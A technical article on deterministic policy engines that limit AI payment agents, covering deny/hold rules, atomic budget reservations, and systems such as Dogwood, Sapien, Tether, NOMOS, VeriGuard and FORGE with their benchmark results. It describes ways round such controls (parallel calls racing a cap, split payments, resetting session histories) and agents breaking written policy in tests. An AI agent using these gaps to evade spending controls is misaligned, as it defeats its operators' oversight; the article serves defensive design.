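deny contains "already paid" if input.invoice.paid == true
deny contains "over the limit" if input.euro_cents > 2000000
deny contains "sanctions match" if input.screening == "match"
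deny contains "embargo" if { some c in input.countries; c in data.embargoed }

hold contains "account unconfirmed" if not input.supplier.account_confirmed == true
hold contains "no order or delivery" if not input.invoice.matched == true
hold contains "payment history unknown" if not input.invoice.paid == false
hold contains "amount unknown" if not input.euro_cents > 0
hold contains "screening not clear" if not input.screening == "clear"
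hold contains "country not listed" if not countries_allowed

countries_allowed if {
  count(input.countries) > 0
  every c in input.countries { c in data.allowed_countries }
}

valid_approval if {
  input.approval.payment == input.payment
  input.approval.approver != input.requester
  input.approval.used == false
  every reason in hold { reason in input.approval.reasons }
}
```

The policy collects reasons to refuse a payment and reasons to hold it. Any reason to refuse results in "deny". If there are none, the engine allows the payment when there are no reasons to hold it or when a valid approval covers all of them. Otherwise, it escalates the payment.

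"Input" contains the facts from the enforcement point, and "data" contains the company's lists. The word "not" succeeds both when a condition is false and when its fact is missing, so the engine holds the payment if the record confirming the bank account is unavailable. Some reasons to refuse, such as a sanctions match, don't use "not", so each has a second rule that holds the payment if the fact is missing.

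The approval has to be for the same payment as the new request, including the same payee, account, amount, currency and date. It also has to list the reasons the approver saw. If a possible sanctions match appears after someone has confirmed the bank account, the old approval is no longer enough.

Adding a reason to refuse or hold a payment can only make this policy stricter, so a department can add one without undoing the treasury's limits. A new "released" rule could make the policy more permissive, so it needs the same care as a new policy in AESP. The code leaves out the daily limit, which depends on other payments.

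### The decision on the Mexican invoice

Suppose the subsidiary's other records are in order. The engine then reaches these results:

| Check | Fact | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | An authorised employee assigned the task of paying this week's invoices | Pass |
| Supplier | Active in the vendor file | Pass |
| Account number | Same as in the vendor file | Pass |
| Changed account | Changed two days ago, with no confirmation | **Hold** |
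| Order and delivery | 100 parts ordered and received at $215 each | Pass |
| Duplicate | No earlier or pending payment | Pass |
| Payment limit | €19,780, against a limit of €20,000 | Pass |
| Countries | Germany and Mexico, and the United States for the dollar transfer | Pass |
| Sanctions | No match for the supplier or its owners | Pass |

The decision is "escalate", because nothing requires a refusal and one reason to hold remains. The amount does not affect the decision, so the engine would also hold a €50 payment to the same account.

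An employee who neither requested the payment nor entered the new account phones the supplier on the old number. If the supplier confirms the change, the employee approves a $21,500 payment to that account on that day for that invoice. The enforcement point runs the policy again with fresh facts, and the engine allows the payment if nothing else has changed.

If the supplier knows nothing about a new account, the employee rejects the payment and restores the old account number. The company should then search for other payments to the false account and check whether the letter's sender changed any other supplier's details.

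## Limits that depend on earlier payments

The checks that held the Mexican invoice all concern that one payment. The company's €50,000 daily cap is a cumulative limit, meaning that it applies to the total of several payments, so an engine can't enforce it by checking each request alone. If the agent proposes three payments of €19,780 in a day, an engine that works this way will allow all three, although they total €59,340.

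Such an engine can't enforce an order of steps either. A request to pay a supplier is the same whether or not the agent looked up the supplier's account first.

The agent could also split one purchase into several payments. Suppose the subsidiary owes €36,000 for an order, and the agent pays €18,000 today and €18,000 tomorrow. Neither payment exceeds the €20,000 limit, and neither day's total exceeds the cap. To catch this, the engine must add up all payments for the purchase order, however many days they span. If someone has split the order too, a threshold on 30-day payments to the supplier may reveal it. But legitimate payments to a regular supplier will also exceed that threshold, so the engine should hold the payment for a person to review instead of refusing it.

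In all these cases, the engine needs a fact about the past. For the daily cap, the enforcement point can read the total from the payment ledger, and the engine can check that

paid today + this payment ≤ €50,000.

This works as long as payments arrive one at a time.

### Two payments at the same moment

Agents often make several tool calls in parallel. Suppose the subsidiary has paid €15,000 today and its agent proposes two payments of €19,780 at once:

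1. The enforcement point reads today's total for the first payment and gets €15,000.
2. Before the first payment goes out, the enforcement point reads the total for the second and also gets €15,000.
3. The engine calculates €34,780 for each payment and allows both.
4. Both payments go out, and the day's total reaches €54,560.

An auditor who replayed either decision would find no error, because each was correct given the facts recorded for it. Ten such payments at once would bring the total to €212,800.

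The solution is to reserve the money during the check. A reservation is an amount that the system sets aside for a payment in progress, and the condition becomes

paid + reserved + this payment ≤ €50,000.

The check and the reservation have to be atomic, meaning that no other payment can come between them. In a database, one instruction can do both:

```
UPDATE budget
SET reserved_cents = reserved_cents + 1978000
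WHERE day = CURRENT_DATE
  AND paid_cents + reserved_cents + 1978000 <= 5000000;
```

The database changes the record only if the payment fits within the limit, and it applies competing changes to the same record one at a time. The first payment reserves €19,780. The second would bring the total to €54,560, so the database changes nothing and the engine doesn't allow the payment. If the company runs several enforcement points, they all have to use the same record.

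The system must also know when to release a reservation:

| Event | Effect on the budget |
|---|---|
| The bank confirms the payment | Move the amount from "reserved" to "paid" |
| The bank rejects the payment | Release the reservation |
| The bank's response never arrives | Keep the reservation until the bank confirms the outcome |
| The payment expires before the enforcement point sends it | Release the reservation and block any later attempt to send it |
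| The supplier refunds the payment | Leave the total unchanged |

A timer alone should never release the money reserved for a payment that has already been sent to the bank, because the payment may still succeed. If a refund of last week's payment increased today's budget, more than €50,000 could leave in one day.

A payment that is waiting for approval should probably not reserve any of the day's budget. Otherwise an attacker could use up the budget with a few payments that nobody will approve. The disadvantage is that the budget may already be spent when the approval comes, and the payment then has to wait until the next day.

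### AESP and APEX

AESP, the design for crypto-asset payments that checks the budget last, counts outstanding reservations. Wang specifies that the software checks the budget and reserves the amount in one step. For a held payment, it reserves the money only after the owner approves the payment. The reservation becomes a debit when the software returns a signed transaction. AESP never releases that amount afterward, even if the transaction seems to have failed, because the agent has a signed copy and could still send it.

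AESP's daily budget covers the last 24 hours instead of a calendar day. With a calendar day, the agent could pay €50,000 just before midnight and another €50,000 just after. The budget limits the loss from an attack but doesn't detect it. Wang notes that a burst of payments can still use up the whole remaining budget within seconds, before the owner can react.

*APEX* (Uddin, Mouzam and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that charges agents for access to online data. When an agent asks for data, the server replies with a price and a reference number. The agent pays and receives a signed token that it can exchange once for the data. The payments are simulated and modelled on UPI, India's instant payment system. The policy allows at most $10 per request and $100 per day.

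APEX calculates the day's spending from records marked SETTLED (the agent has paid) or CONSUMED (the agent has also used its token). It sensibly ignores unpaid price quotes, but it also ignores INITIATED payments, whose settlement has started.

This leaves a gap if the check and the settlement are separate steps, as they appear to be in the published description. Suppose the agent has spent $90 of a $100 budget and makes two $10 payments at once. Both checks could use the $90 total and pass, and spending would reach $110. Uddin and colleagues argue that spending can't exceed the budget if each check comes before its payment is settled. This example meets that condition, so the argument also has to assume that no other payment settles between a payment's check and its settlement.

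Counting only settled payments would be safe if the check and the settlement happened in one database transaction, or if the server handled one payment at a time. With a real bank, a payment could stay in progress for hours, and APEX would then need reservations. Uddin and colleagues leave real payment providers and a study of simultaneous requests to future work.

Their experiment compared free access, payment without spending limits and payment with them. They ran six scenarios twice under each arrangement. At $10 a request, the spending figures correspond to one run of each scenario:

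| Scenario | Requests in both runs | Success rate with limits | Spending without limits | Spending with limits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Normal use | 40 | 50.0% | $200 | $100 |
| Overspending | 30 | 66.7% | $150 | $100 |
| Reused tokens | 20 | 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Invalid tokens | 20 | 0% | $0 | $0 |
| Tokens used after a short delay | 10 | 100% | $50 | $50 |
| Repeated payment requests | 10 | 100% | $50 | $50 |
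| Reported overall | | 52.8% | $550 | $400 |

Uddin and colleagues report that the limits reduced spending by 27.3%. The whole reduction comes from the first two scenarios, in which the cap stopped the agent at $100. Sending twice as many normal requests in each run would have made the reduction larger without the cap working any better.

The 52.8% reported as the success rate for legitimate requests is the plain average of all six rates in the table, including two from attack scenarios, for which 0% is the right result. In the experiment, spending did stop exactly at the cap. But none of the scenarios was designed to test competing payments, so the results can't show whether the gap exists in practice.

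### Dogwood

Dogwood, the extension of Cedar that AWS released in August 2026, lets a rule refer to a history of events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* describes three kinds of event for each tool. A "request" event records an authorised tool call, a "response" event records that the tool finished successfully, and an "error" event records a refusal or a failure.

InfoQ lists four operators for questions about this history:

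- `formerly` tests whether something happened within a given period.
- `count_within` counts how often it happened.
- `count_distinct_within` counts different values, such as the number of suppliers paid.
- `sum_within` adds up a value, such as the amount of each payment.

Before Cedar decides, Dogwood's interpreter evaluates the conditions that depend on the history and puts the result in a field of the request's context. Cedar then reads the field like any other fact. The decision is still deterministic, but an auditor needs the history to repeat it. Cedar's tools for mathematically analysing rules don't support these conditions.

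AWS's announcement warns that adding up response events instead of request events recreates the race between two payments. If an agent makes three $2,000 transfers at once under a $5,000 cap, a rule that adds up response events allows all three because none has completed yet, while a rule that adds up request events refuses the third.

Counting requests therefore works much like a reservation, except that a failed payment stays in the total until the period ends. Subtracting error events to correct this would be dangerous, because they also include refused payments, which never entered the total. An agent could then enlarge its budget by proposing payments that the engine refuses.

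One of AWS's own examples seems to have the same weakness. It allows a transfer only if no transfer has finished since the last approval, so that each approval works once. But if two transfers were made at the same moment, neither would have finished when the other was checked, so both would go through on one approval.

Adapted from AWS's example of a spending cap, the subsidiary's daily cap could look like this:

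```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_money",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<the company's gateway>"
)
when temporal {
  exists (spent: Long).
    (sum cents for (cents: Long), (moment: Timepoint).
      where (formerly within 24h (
        AgentCore::Action::"Bank___transfer_money"::request{
          eventResource: resource, input.euro_cents: cents
        } && tp(moment)))) == spent
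    && spent > 5000000
};
```

Under this rule, the engine refuses a transfer if the total for the last 24 hours, including that transfer, would exceed €50,000. The variable "moment" records when each payment happened, so two payments of the same amount count separately.

A weakness of the rule is that the amount it adds up has to be a field of the tool call. The Mexican invoice is in dollars, so the agent would also have to supply the amount in euros. A misled agent could report one euro for every payment, so the payment tool must compare the two amounts at the treasury's exchange rate and reject the call if they don't agree.

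A bigger problem is that the history in AgentCore Policy covers only one session, a series of tool calls with the same session number. The calling software generates this number, so it can reset the total by starting a new session. AWS warns against relying on such limits to stop a determined caller. According to HKU SPACE AI Hub's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), any change to the rules also ends existing sessions. If the subsidiary edited an unrelated rule at noon, the €15,000 it paid in the morning would presumably no longer count toward the total.

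The rule above therefore sets a cap per session, not per day. Dogwood is useful for keeping a cooperative agent within its limits during one task, but the subsidiary should enforce its daily cap with reservations in its own ledger.

### Rules about sequences and data

Dogwood can also enforce an order of steps. In one of AWS's examples, the agent may transfer money only to an account that a lookup returned within the last hour.

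Sapien, the Google system that writes a policy for each task, describes the whole permitted sequence in one expression. For the request "Pay my Acme invoice", it could be:

```
read_invoices@found . pay(vendor="Acme", amount=PREDICATE(is_listed))
```

The full stop means "then", and "@found" stores the invoices so a small program, "is_listed", can check the amount against them. The expression contains only one payment, so after that payment the engine refuses any other. The agent can't split the invoice, because half the amount doesn't appear on it. Other symbols allow a choice between steps, a repeated step, or two sequences the agent may interleave. If a task depends on a document the agent hasn't read yet, such as a to-do list, Sapien can leave a gap in the policy and fill it in later.

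Sapien updates its record of the agent's progress when a call returns, not when it checks the call. If the surrounding software sent a second payment before the first returned, both could pass. The software therefore has to run payments one at a time.

Tiffany and colleagues also tested a plain list of permitted tools for each task against the same attacks. The lists blocked 83% to 87% of them on AgentDojo, roughly 7 to 11 points below Sapien's rate, and 32% on Toolathlon, half of Sapien's rate. Sapien also restricts the values in each call, so its advantage can't be attributed to sequences alone. With Sapien, agents finished only one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than without a policy, but writing each policy took 43 to 100 seconds on average.

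Nobody has proved that Sapien's policies are correct. A language model writes them, and 16% of the successful attacks on Toolathlon got through because the model wrote a looser policy than it could have. Each policy also covers only one task, so if ten tasks each pay one invoice, no policy tracks the combined total.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that run commands on a computer, where it often matters what happened to some data. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to upload a harmless report. It then copies a confidential inventory into the report and runs the same upload command again. Tether blocks the second upload because each file has a confidentiality label, and copying a file also copies its label. This works through any number of intermediate files, whereas a Dogwood rule has to list each step it should follow.

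Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and holds the command's network requests. It checks what the command does against the policy, then keeps or discards the changes.

Sistla and colleagues used Lean, the language behind Cedar's proofs, to verify four general properties:

- Adding a permissive rule can't override a refusal.
- No other rule can bypass a policy marked as required.
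- The order of the rules doesn't matter.
- A refused action doesn't change any label.

Sistla and colleagues also proved seven statements about the policy in their experiment, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs cover sequences of any length, but they assume that Tether correctly identifies what each command does, which the researchers tested but did not prove. In one test, an AI attacker succeeded in 40% of attempts at first and in none after they fixed the faults.

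On two sets of recorded coding tasks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and wrongly stopped 4.7% of 1,590 harmless runs. Claude Code's Auto Mode, which uses a model judge, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and stopped 9.7% of the harmless runs. When it also received Tether's policy, it caught 89.2% and stopped 3.5%.

The comparison that produced the perfect score included only runs whose actions Tether could fully track. It left out attacks that used databases or background programs, and attacks that depended on the meaning of what the agent wrote. Sistla and colleagues also refined their policy on runs from the same benchmarks, so false alarms may be more common on new tasks.

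Labels could stop a payments agent from copying a confidential price list into an email to a supplier, but they are less suited to deciding whether to pay. Every invoice is untrusted text, so a rule that blocked payments after the agent had read untrusted text would block every payment. Tether also doesn't keep counts or running totals yet, so it can't enforce the daily cap.

### Several agents with one budget

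If three agents each have a daily cap of €50,000, the subsidiary could pay out €150,000 in a day without any agent exceeding its limit. Payments should therefore be totalled per budget rather than per agent or session.

AESP does this for agents that work under another agent. It sets aside a sub-agent's limits from its parent's remaining budget and deducts the sub-agent's spending from that budget, so the whole group can't exceed the top agent's limits. But two agents directly under the owner have separate totals, so the owner has to make sure their limits add up to an acceptable amount.

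Giving each agent a fixed share of the budget is safe, but it can block payments that the full budget would cover. If the subsidiary gave three agents €15,000 each, none of them could pay the €19,780 invoice, even on a day with no other payments. With a shared €50,000, any of them could pay it, but one faulty agent could use up the whole budget. The company can combine the two by reserving money from the shared budget for every payment and also limiting each agent to, say, €30,000. The three limits add up to €90,000, but the shared budget still caps the total at €50,000.

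The company's policy limits "total daily payments", which presumably includes employees' payments through the ordinary process. If an employee paid the first €15,000 today, that payment appears in the company's ledger but not in any agent's history. An employee's payment can also race with an agent's, just as two agents' payments can, so it has to reserve money from the same budget. If the company meant to limit only its agents' spending, it should state that in the written policy.

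## Turning written policy into working rules

A policy engine applies its rules exactly, so a mistake in translating a company's written policy into rules affects every decision that uses the faulty rule. A model judge avoids this translation because it reads the original policy. Supporters of fixed rules reply that language models can now do most of the translating, and that software or people can catch the models' mistakes. The two sides disagree about how many of those mistakes such checks will catch.

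A translated rule can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the subsidiary's policy says, "Confirm a supplier's new bank account before paying into it."

- **The rule may not work.** If it looks for the confirmation in the tool call, which has no such field, it will block either every payment or none.
- **The rule may work but not do what its text says.** A rule that refuses all payments to changed accounts would go on refusing them after someone had confirmed the account.
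- **The text may not say what the company wants.** An email from the supplier would satisfy this sentence, but the company wanted a phone call to the old number.

The refund rule in AWS's documentation, which would refuse a refund of exactly $500, has the second fault.

### How NOMOS translates a policy

NOMOS, which Yu and colleagues at the company Corners described in October 2026, turns a policy document into rules in four passes:

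1. **Parse.** An ordinary program splits the document into clauses.
2. **Extract.** A language model turns each clause into candidate rules of the form "block these tools when this condition holds". It has to choose the condition from a fixed list. Because its answers vary, it does this five times.
3. **Resolve.** A program checks every candidate for known faults and repairs or rejects the faulty ones. It then merges duplicates and drops candidates that most of the five runs did not produce.
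4. **Materialize.** A program writes out the remaining rules, each with the policy sentence it came from, and reports every repair and rejection.

For example, the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks the tool for changing a reservation's flights when the cabin is basic economy. Only the second pass uses a model, and the policy engine that enforces the finished rules uses none.

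A person has to write the list of conditions and the code that evaluates them beforehand, and record which fields each condition reads and which tools can satisfy it. The third pass can then find many faults just by comparing these names with the tool definitions. But NOMOS can't translate a clause if no condition on the list fits it. The subsidiary's programmers would still have to write "the account changed and nobody has confirmed it" as a condition before the model could use it.

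### Faults in the extracted rules

Yu and colleagues ran NOMOS on an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies. The retail policy tells the agent to authenticate each customer at the start by finding their user ID from an email address, or from a name and zip code. The model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that look up the ID, until the agent had authenticated the customer. Under that rule, the agent could never have authenticated anyone. NOMOS found this deadlock in four retail candidates and removed the lookup tools from the rule.

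The subsidiary would have the same problem if it blocked all tool calls until someone confirmed the new bank account, because that would also block the call that asks an employee to confirm it.

Eight candidate rules for the airline and one for retail checked a field that the tool does not have. Five of them applied a travel insurance condition to the flight-change tool, which takes no insurance details. Such a rule would block the tool permanently. In a version of NOMOS for another benchmark, the same fault meant that prohibitions had no effect. In tests on a simulated workplace chat, all 15 successful attacks used tools that a prohibition with this fault was supposed to guard.

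| | Airline | Retail |
|---|---:|---:|
| Candidates from five runs | 79 | 53 |
| Rejected as faulty | 24 | 2 |
| Rejected because too few runs produced them | 3 | 1 |
| Merged with duplicates | 42 | 45 |
| Rules enforced | 10 | 5 |

NOMOS also repaired five candidates in each domain. The model translated each policy five times, so most of the drop from 79 to 10 and from 53 to 5 comes from merging duplicates.

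A better measure of the checks comes from a separate set of candidates, on which Yu and colleagues switched off the whole third pass. Every rule could function with the checks on, but without them 8 of the 14 resulting airline rules and 3 of the 5 retail rules could not.

A more capable model made some of the same mistakes. Six of its 91 candidate airline rules read a missing field. It also produced a rule that required authentication before the agent could use any of the 14 airline tools, none of which can authenticate a customer. This rule would have blocked every call, but a second round of checks removed it when the engine loaded the rules.

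The checks test for deadlocks one rule at a time, so they miss a pair of rules that each block the tool needed to satisfy the other. Yu and colleagues wrote such a pair, and the engine loaded it without reporting a problem.

### Results on τ²-bench

τ²-bench is a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent has to follow a written policy. Yu and colleagues ran 50 airline tasks five times each and 114 retail tasks four times each, with a small open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent. The agent had the written policy in its prompt whether or not the engine was running.

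| | Airline, no engine | Airline, with engine | Retail, no engine | Retail, with engine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Calls that changed data | 353 | 116 | 611 | 582 |
| Calls that broke the policy | 234 | 3 | 188 | 40 |
| Violation rate | 66.3% | 2.6% | 30.8% | 6.9% |
| Tasks completed | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |
| Tasks completed without a violation | 32.4% | 47.6% | 41.0% | 47.8% |

The violation rate covers only calls to tools that change data, and excludes calls that the engine refused. The researchers determined which calls broke the policy using separate sets of 16 airline and 11 retail rules that they had written by hand, because measuring violations with the engine's own rules would have been circular.

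In the airline tasks, the engine blocked 226 calls and the agent made a third as many changes, so violations fell partly because the agent did less. This doesn't explain the retail result, where the number of changes hardly fell.

About half of the violations without the engine depend on how one sentence is read. Both policies require the agent to list the details of a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. Yu and colleagues count each "yes" as permission for one change. If one "yes" can cover several changes that the agent announced together, the violation rates without the engine drop to 36.8% for the airline and 13.6% for the retailer, compared with 2.6% and 5.3% with the engine. The reduction is still large, but a company would have to choose one reading before it could say how often its agent breaks the policy.

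The engine probably helped the agent complete airline tasks, with a gain of 8.4 points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 18.0). The evidence is clearer for repeated success, where the chance of completing a task in all three attempts rose from 23% to 37%. τ²-bench judges these tasks largely by the final state of the database, so a forbidden cancellation usually fails the task. If the engine refuses the cancellation, the agent can still try something else.

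The small fall in retail completion could be due to chance. The share of retail tasks that ended without a violation rose by 6.8 points, but the gain is only 0.7 points if one "yes" can approve several changes.

Some of the remaining violations come from clauses that NOMOS did not translate. Of the 40 in retail, 21 broke the clauses on where refunds may go or against exchanging an item for the same item. The hand-written rules also missed these cases until an audit found them, and adding them raised the measured retail violation rate with the engine from 3.3% to 6.9%. There may be other gaps, because NOMOS extracted candidates from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. If both sets of rules omit a clause, the engine doesn't enforce it and the violation rate excludes breaches of it.

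The basic-economy rule has a different error. It blocks a tool that also changes the cabin, but elsewhere the policy lets basic-economy passengers upgrade their cabin if they keep the same flights. Yu and colleagues identified four calls in successful runs that the rule would have wrongly refused. The hand-written rules contain the same mistake, so comparing them with the compiled rules couldn't reveal it. The hand-written rules would also have refused all 228 calls that the compiled rules would have refused in the airline runs.

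The company has published the rules but not the compiler, so outsiders can inspect the translation but can't repeat it.

### Testing rules on recorded traffic

NOMOS can also test new rules before anyone enforces them. It takes recorded conversations in which the agent completed its task without the engine, runs their tool calls through the rules and counts the refusals. If a rule would have refused at least 90% of the calls to one tool, NOMOS flags that pairing of rule and tool for repair.

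In a trial on a telephone company's policy, this caught an error that had passed every check in the third pass. The policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The translated rule prohibited payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time the agent should send one. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. The same condition applied to the tool for reactivating a phone line, where it refused none of 44 calls, so NOMOS kept that part.

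This is the only known error that the test has caught, and Yu and colleagues cite it to explain their choice of a 90% threshold. The test flagged nothing in the airline or retail rules. It missed an error in the basic-economy rule, which the researchers found only by examining individual refusals. A company should therefore check a sample of refusals even when no rule reaches the threshold.

The count of refusals can also be misleading, because a successful conversation may contain calls that broke the policy. A recorded conversation also continues as if the refused call had gone through, whereas a live agent could ask for the missing confirmation and try again.

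The subsidiary could first test the rules on payments that its employees made before it had an agent. These would expose a rule that wrongly refused every payment to a changed account, including those that someone had confirmed by phone. But legitimate payments can't reveal a missing rule, because the engine should allow them anyway. The test also needs payments that the engine should stop, such as a second payment of the same invoice, a payment to an unconfirmed account and one of €20,000.01. Somebody who knows the policy should write down the right decision for each of these before the test.

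### Cedar with a checker and a critic

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates written policies into Cedar. One model writes the rules, and Cedar's tools check them for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, rules that have no effect and rules that conflict. A second model then judges whether the rules match the written policy. If either check finds a problem, the first model receives the objections and tries again.

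The researchers, at the company Sondera, tested this on a policy of 88 rules for an agent that handles medical records. Hong and colleagues had written that policy with a model's help and coded 23 of its rules by hand. With the hand-coded rules in place, none of 300 recorded runs of ordinary tasks broke any of those 23, but the new Cedar rules would have blocked 167 of the same runs.

Mondl and colleagues take this as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy. They probably do, although some of the Cedar rules came from Hong and colleagues' program code instead of the written policy. But the number of blocked runs doesn't show whether the blocks were right. The Cedar rules stopped 85 of the 86 runs in which the agent tried to change a record. This might be acceptable if the agent could have satisfied the rules after a refusal, for instance by asking for confirmation. Otherwise, the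 rules would have made the agent useless for changing records. The recordings don't show which was the case, and Mondl and colleagues did not measure how many tasks an agent could finish under their rules. They warn, however, that developers may switch protection off if rules are too strict.

### VeriGuard's proofs

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, aim for a mathematical proof. In this Google system, a model writes the policy as a Python function, together with a formal contract that states what the function must do. The system then puts them through three stages:

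1. It looks for ambiguities in the policy and asks the user about them. If no user is available, a model picks the most plausible reading.
2. It generates tests and revises the function until it passes them or the system reaches a set number of attempts.
3. A program called Nagini tries to prove that the function satisfies the contract. If the proof fails, the error goes back to the model for another attempt.

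The proof has the form

{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>}

which means that if the conditions *C*<sub>pre</sub> hold before the function *p* runs, the conditions *C*<sub>post</sub> will hold afterwards. For the subsidiary, *C*<sub>pre</sub> could be that the amount is a positive whole number of cents, and *C*<sub>post</sub> that the function allows the payment only if the amount is at most 2,000,000. The proof covers every possible amount, whereas tests cover only some. But if the model misreads the limit as €200,000 and writes that into both the function and the contract, the proof still succeeds. Miculicich and colleagues accordingly say that a user has to check the contract by hand.

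On Agent Security Bench, a set of attacks on agents in ten settings, VeriGuard reduced the average success rate of attacks from 51.9% to zero with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A model judge with the same information also stopped every attack, but the agent then completed only 40.2% of its tasks, compared with 63.3% under VeriGuard. When the researchers added VeriGuard's stages one at a time, the success rate of attacks reached zero before they added the proof. The proof may still prevent rare errors, but this experiment doesn't show how much it adds.

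VeriGuard also uses a model each time it checks an action, to extract the values the function needs from the agent's text. If the model reads €2,000 where the agent proposed €200,000, the function will apply its rules correctly to the wrong amount and allow the payment. A payment system can avoid this by taking the amount directly from the tool call.

### FORGE's Datalog rules

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, present FORGE, which they first called PCAS. It uses Datalog, a language in which a program derives new facts from known ones. For example:

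```
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Tainted(a), HasSecret(a).
```

Under this rule, the engine refuses an action that sends data outside the company if the action depends on both untrusted text and secret data. FORGE records which messages and tool results each action could depend on, so the rules can refer to an action's history.

A model can translate a written policy into Datalog, but this step "carries no formal guarantee", according to Palumbo and colleagues. Before enforcement, they therefore require checks that every requirement in the text has at least one rule (coverage) and that every rule is justified by the text (faithfulness). Yu and colleagues say that FORGE's checks include human review. FORGE does guarantee that an action never runs if the Datalog rules deny it, provided that every action passes through the engine and the recorded facts are correct.

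FORGE's airline rules avoid NOMOS's mistake about basic economy because they refuse a change only if it affects the flights. But they are looser about confirmation, accepting a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation, even one about a different reservation, whereas NOMOS requires a new "yes" for each change. Two careful translations of the same sentence can therefore produce different decisions.

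The coverage check also left FORGE without a rule to enforce the limit of one tool call at a time, which is in both the airline and retail policies. With FORGE running, the agents still made several calls at once in 34% of the airline turns in which they used tools.

Uchibeke reports that the first version of FORGE raised compliance from 48% to 93%. Palumbo and colleagues tested the current version with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same τ²-bench tasks that NOMOS used. With FORGE, average task completion rose from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. The airline gain came from the combinations of task and model in which FORGE blocked something at least once. Completion rose from 38.6% to 69.7% in those combinations and stayed at 84.8% in the others.

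These figures aren't comparable with the fall in violations under NOMOS, because an agent can complete a task while breaking the policy. In 17 retail runs without FORGE, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, which the policy forbids, and 13 of those runs still received full marks.

### Which errors each method can find

| Method | Does the rule work? | Does it do what its text says? | Does the text say what the company wants? |
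|---|---|---|---|
| NOMOS | A program checks each rule | Majority vote and recorded traffic find some errors | Not checked |
| Cedar with a critic | Cedar's tools check the rules | A second model gives its opinion | Not checked |
| VeriGuard | Tests and a proof | The proof shows this only if the contract matches the text | Questions to the user can reveal ambiguity |
| FORGE | Software can look for contradictions and redundant rules | Coverage and faithfulness checks, with review by a person | Failed checks can reveal ambiguity |

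Software can reliably find many rules that don't work, so a company that uses a model to translate its policy should run these checks. None of the four methods guarantees that a working rule does what the policy text says. For a payment policy with a few dozen rules, a person can compare each rule with the sentence it came from, then look for sentences that have no rule. The comparison has to include the surrounding clauses, because a wrong rule can look right beside its own sentence, as the basic-economy rule does.

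If a sentence has two reasonable readings, somebody with authority over the policy should choose one and rewrite the sentence, rather than leave the choice to a programmer or a model. The subsidiary's treasurer could change "confirm a supplier's new bank account" to "phone the supplier on the number we held before the change". The rule can then require a call record that includes the number dialled, and the engine can compare that number with the old entry in the vendor file.

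## Finding conflicts between regulatory frameworks

The subsidiary's treasurer can rewrite an unclear sentence in the company's policy, but not in the laws the company has to follow. The subsidiary is German, so German and EU law apply to it, and some US law also applies because its owner is American. Each of these is a regulatory framework, a body of rules from one authority. Even with every rule correctly coded, the subsidiary might still be unable to obey them all.

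### Which differences are conflicts

Two norms conflict if both apply and obeying one means breaking the other. *Handling irresolvable conflicts in the Semantic Web* (Robaldo and Pozzato, 2024) takes this definition from the legal theorist Hans Kelsen. In its example, people must leave a building if there is a fire inside and must stay in it if there is a sandstorm outside. If both happen at once, people have to break one of the rules. This is unfortunate but possible, unlike a contradiction, such as an animal being both a dog and a cat.

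Many differences between frameworks are less serious, as these invented rules about keeping records show:

| First norm | Second norm | Can a company obey both? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep records for at least 5 years | Keep records for at least 10 years | Yes, by keeping them for 10 |
| Companies may keep records for 10 years | Delete records after 5 years | Yes, by deleting them after 5 |
| Delete a customer's records on request, unless another law requires keeping them | Keep records for at least 5 years | Yes, because the first norm makes an exception |
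| Delete records after 5 years | Keep records for at least 10 years | No |

In the first row, the company obeys both norms by following the stricter one. Robaldo and Pozzato count the second row as a conflict, because a company that used its permission would break the prohibition. But the company can still act lawfully, because it doesn't have to use the permission. The last row is the only one in which the company cannot act lawfully.

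Frameworks may also define similar terms differently. Most US sanctions apply to "US persons", which generally leaves out foreign subsidiaries. The US regulations on Cuba apply to "persons subject to the jurisdiction of the United States", which includes foreign companies that Americans own or control. If a programmer treats the two terms as the same, the engine will apply the Cuba rules to too few companies or the other sanctions to too many. A lawyer has to settle what the terms cover before anyone can tell whether the norms conflict.

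### Asking a solver for a conflicting case

An SMT solver is a program that finds values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, or reports that none exist. A company can use one to search for conflicts before any payment runs into them:

1. Write each norm as a scope (whom it covers), a condition (when it applies), an act and a modality (whether the act is required, forbidden or permitted).
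2. Map the terms of both frameworks to a shared vocabulary.
3. Add facts that limit what is possible, for example that one payment can't be both in cash and by card.
4. Ask the solver for a case in which one framework requires an act that the other forbids.
5. Have a lawyer check whether the case could really happen and whether either framework has an exception for it.
6. Add any missing exception or fact and ask again.

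The question in step 4 is whether there are a case *x* and an act *a* such that

*S*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) ∧ *S*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) ∧ *O*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *x*) ∧ *F*<sub>2</sub>(*a*, *x*)

Here *S*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) and *S*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) mean that case *x* is within the scope of framework 1 and framework 2, respectively. *O*<sub>1</sub>(*a*, *x*) means that framework 1 requires act *a* in case *x*, and *F*<sub>2</sub>(*a*, *x*) means that framework 2 forbids it. *O*<sub>1</sub> and *F*<sub>2</sub> include the conditions of the norms.

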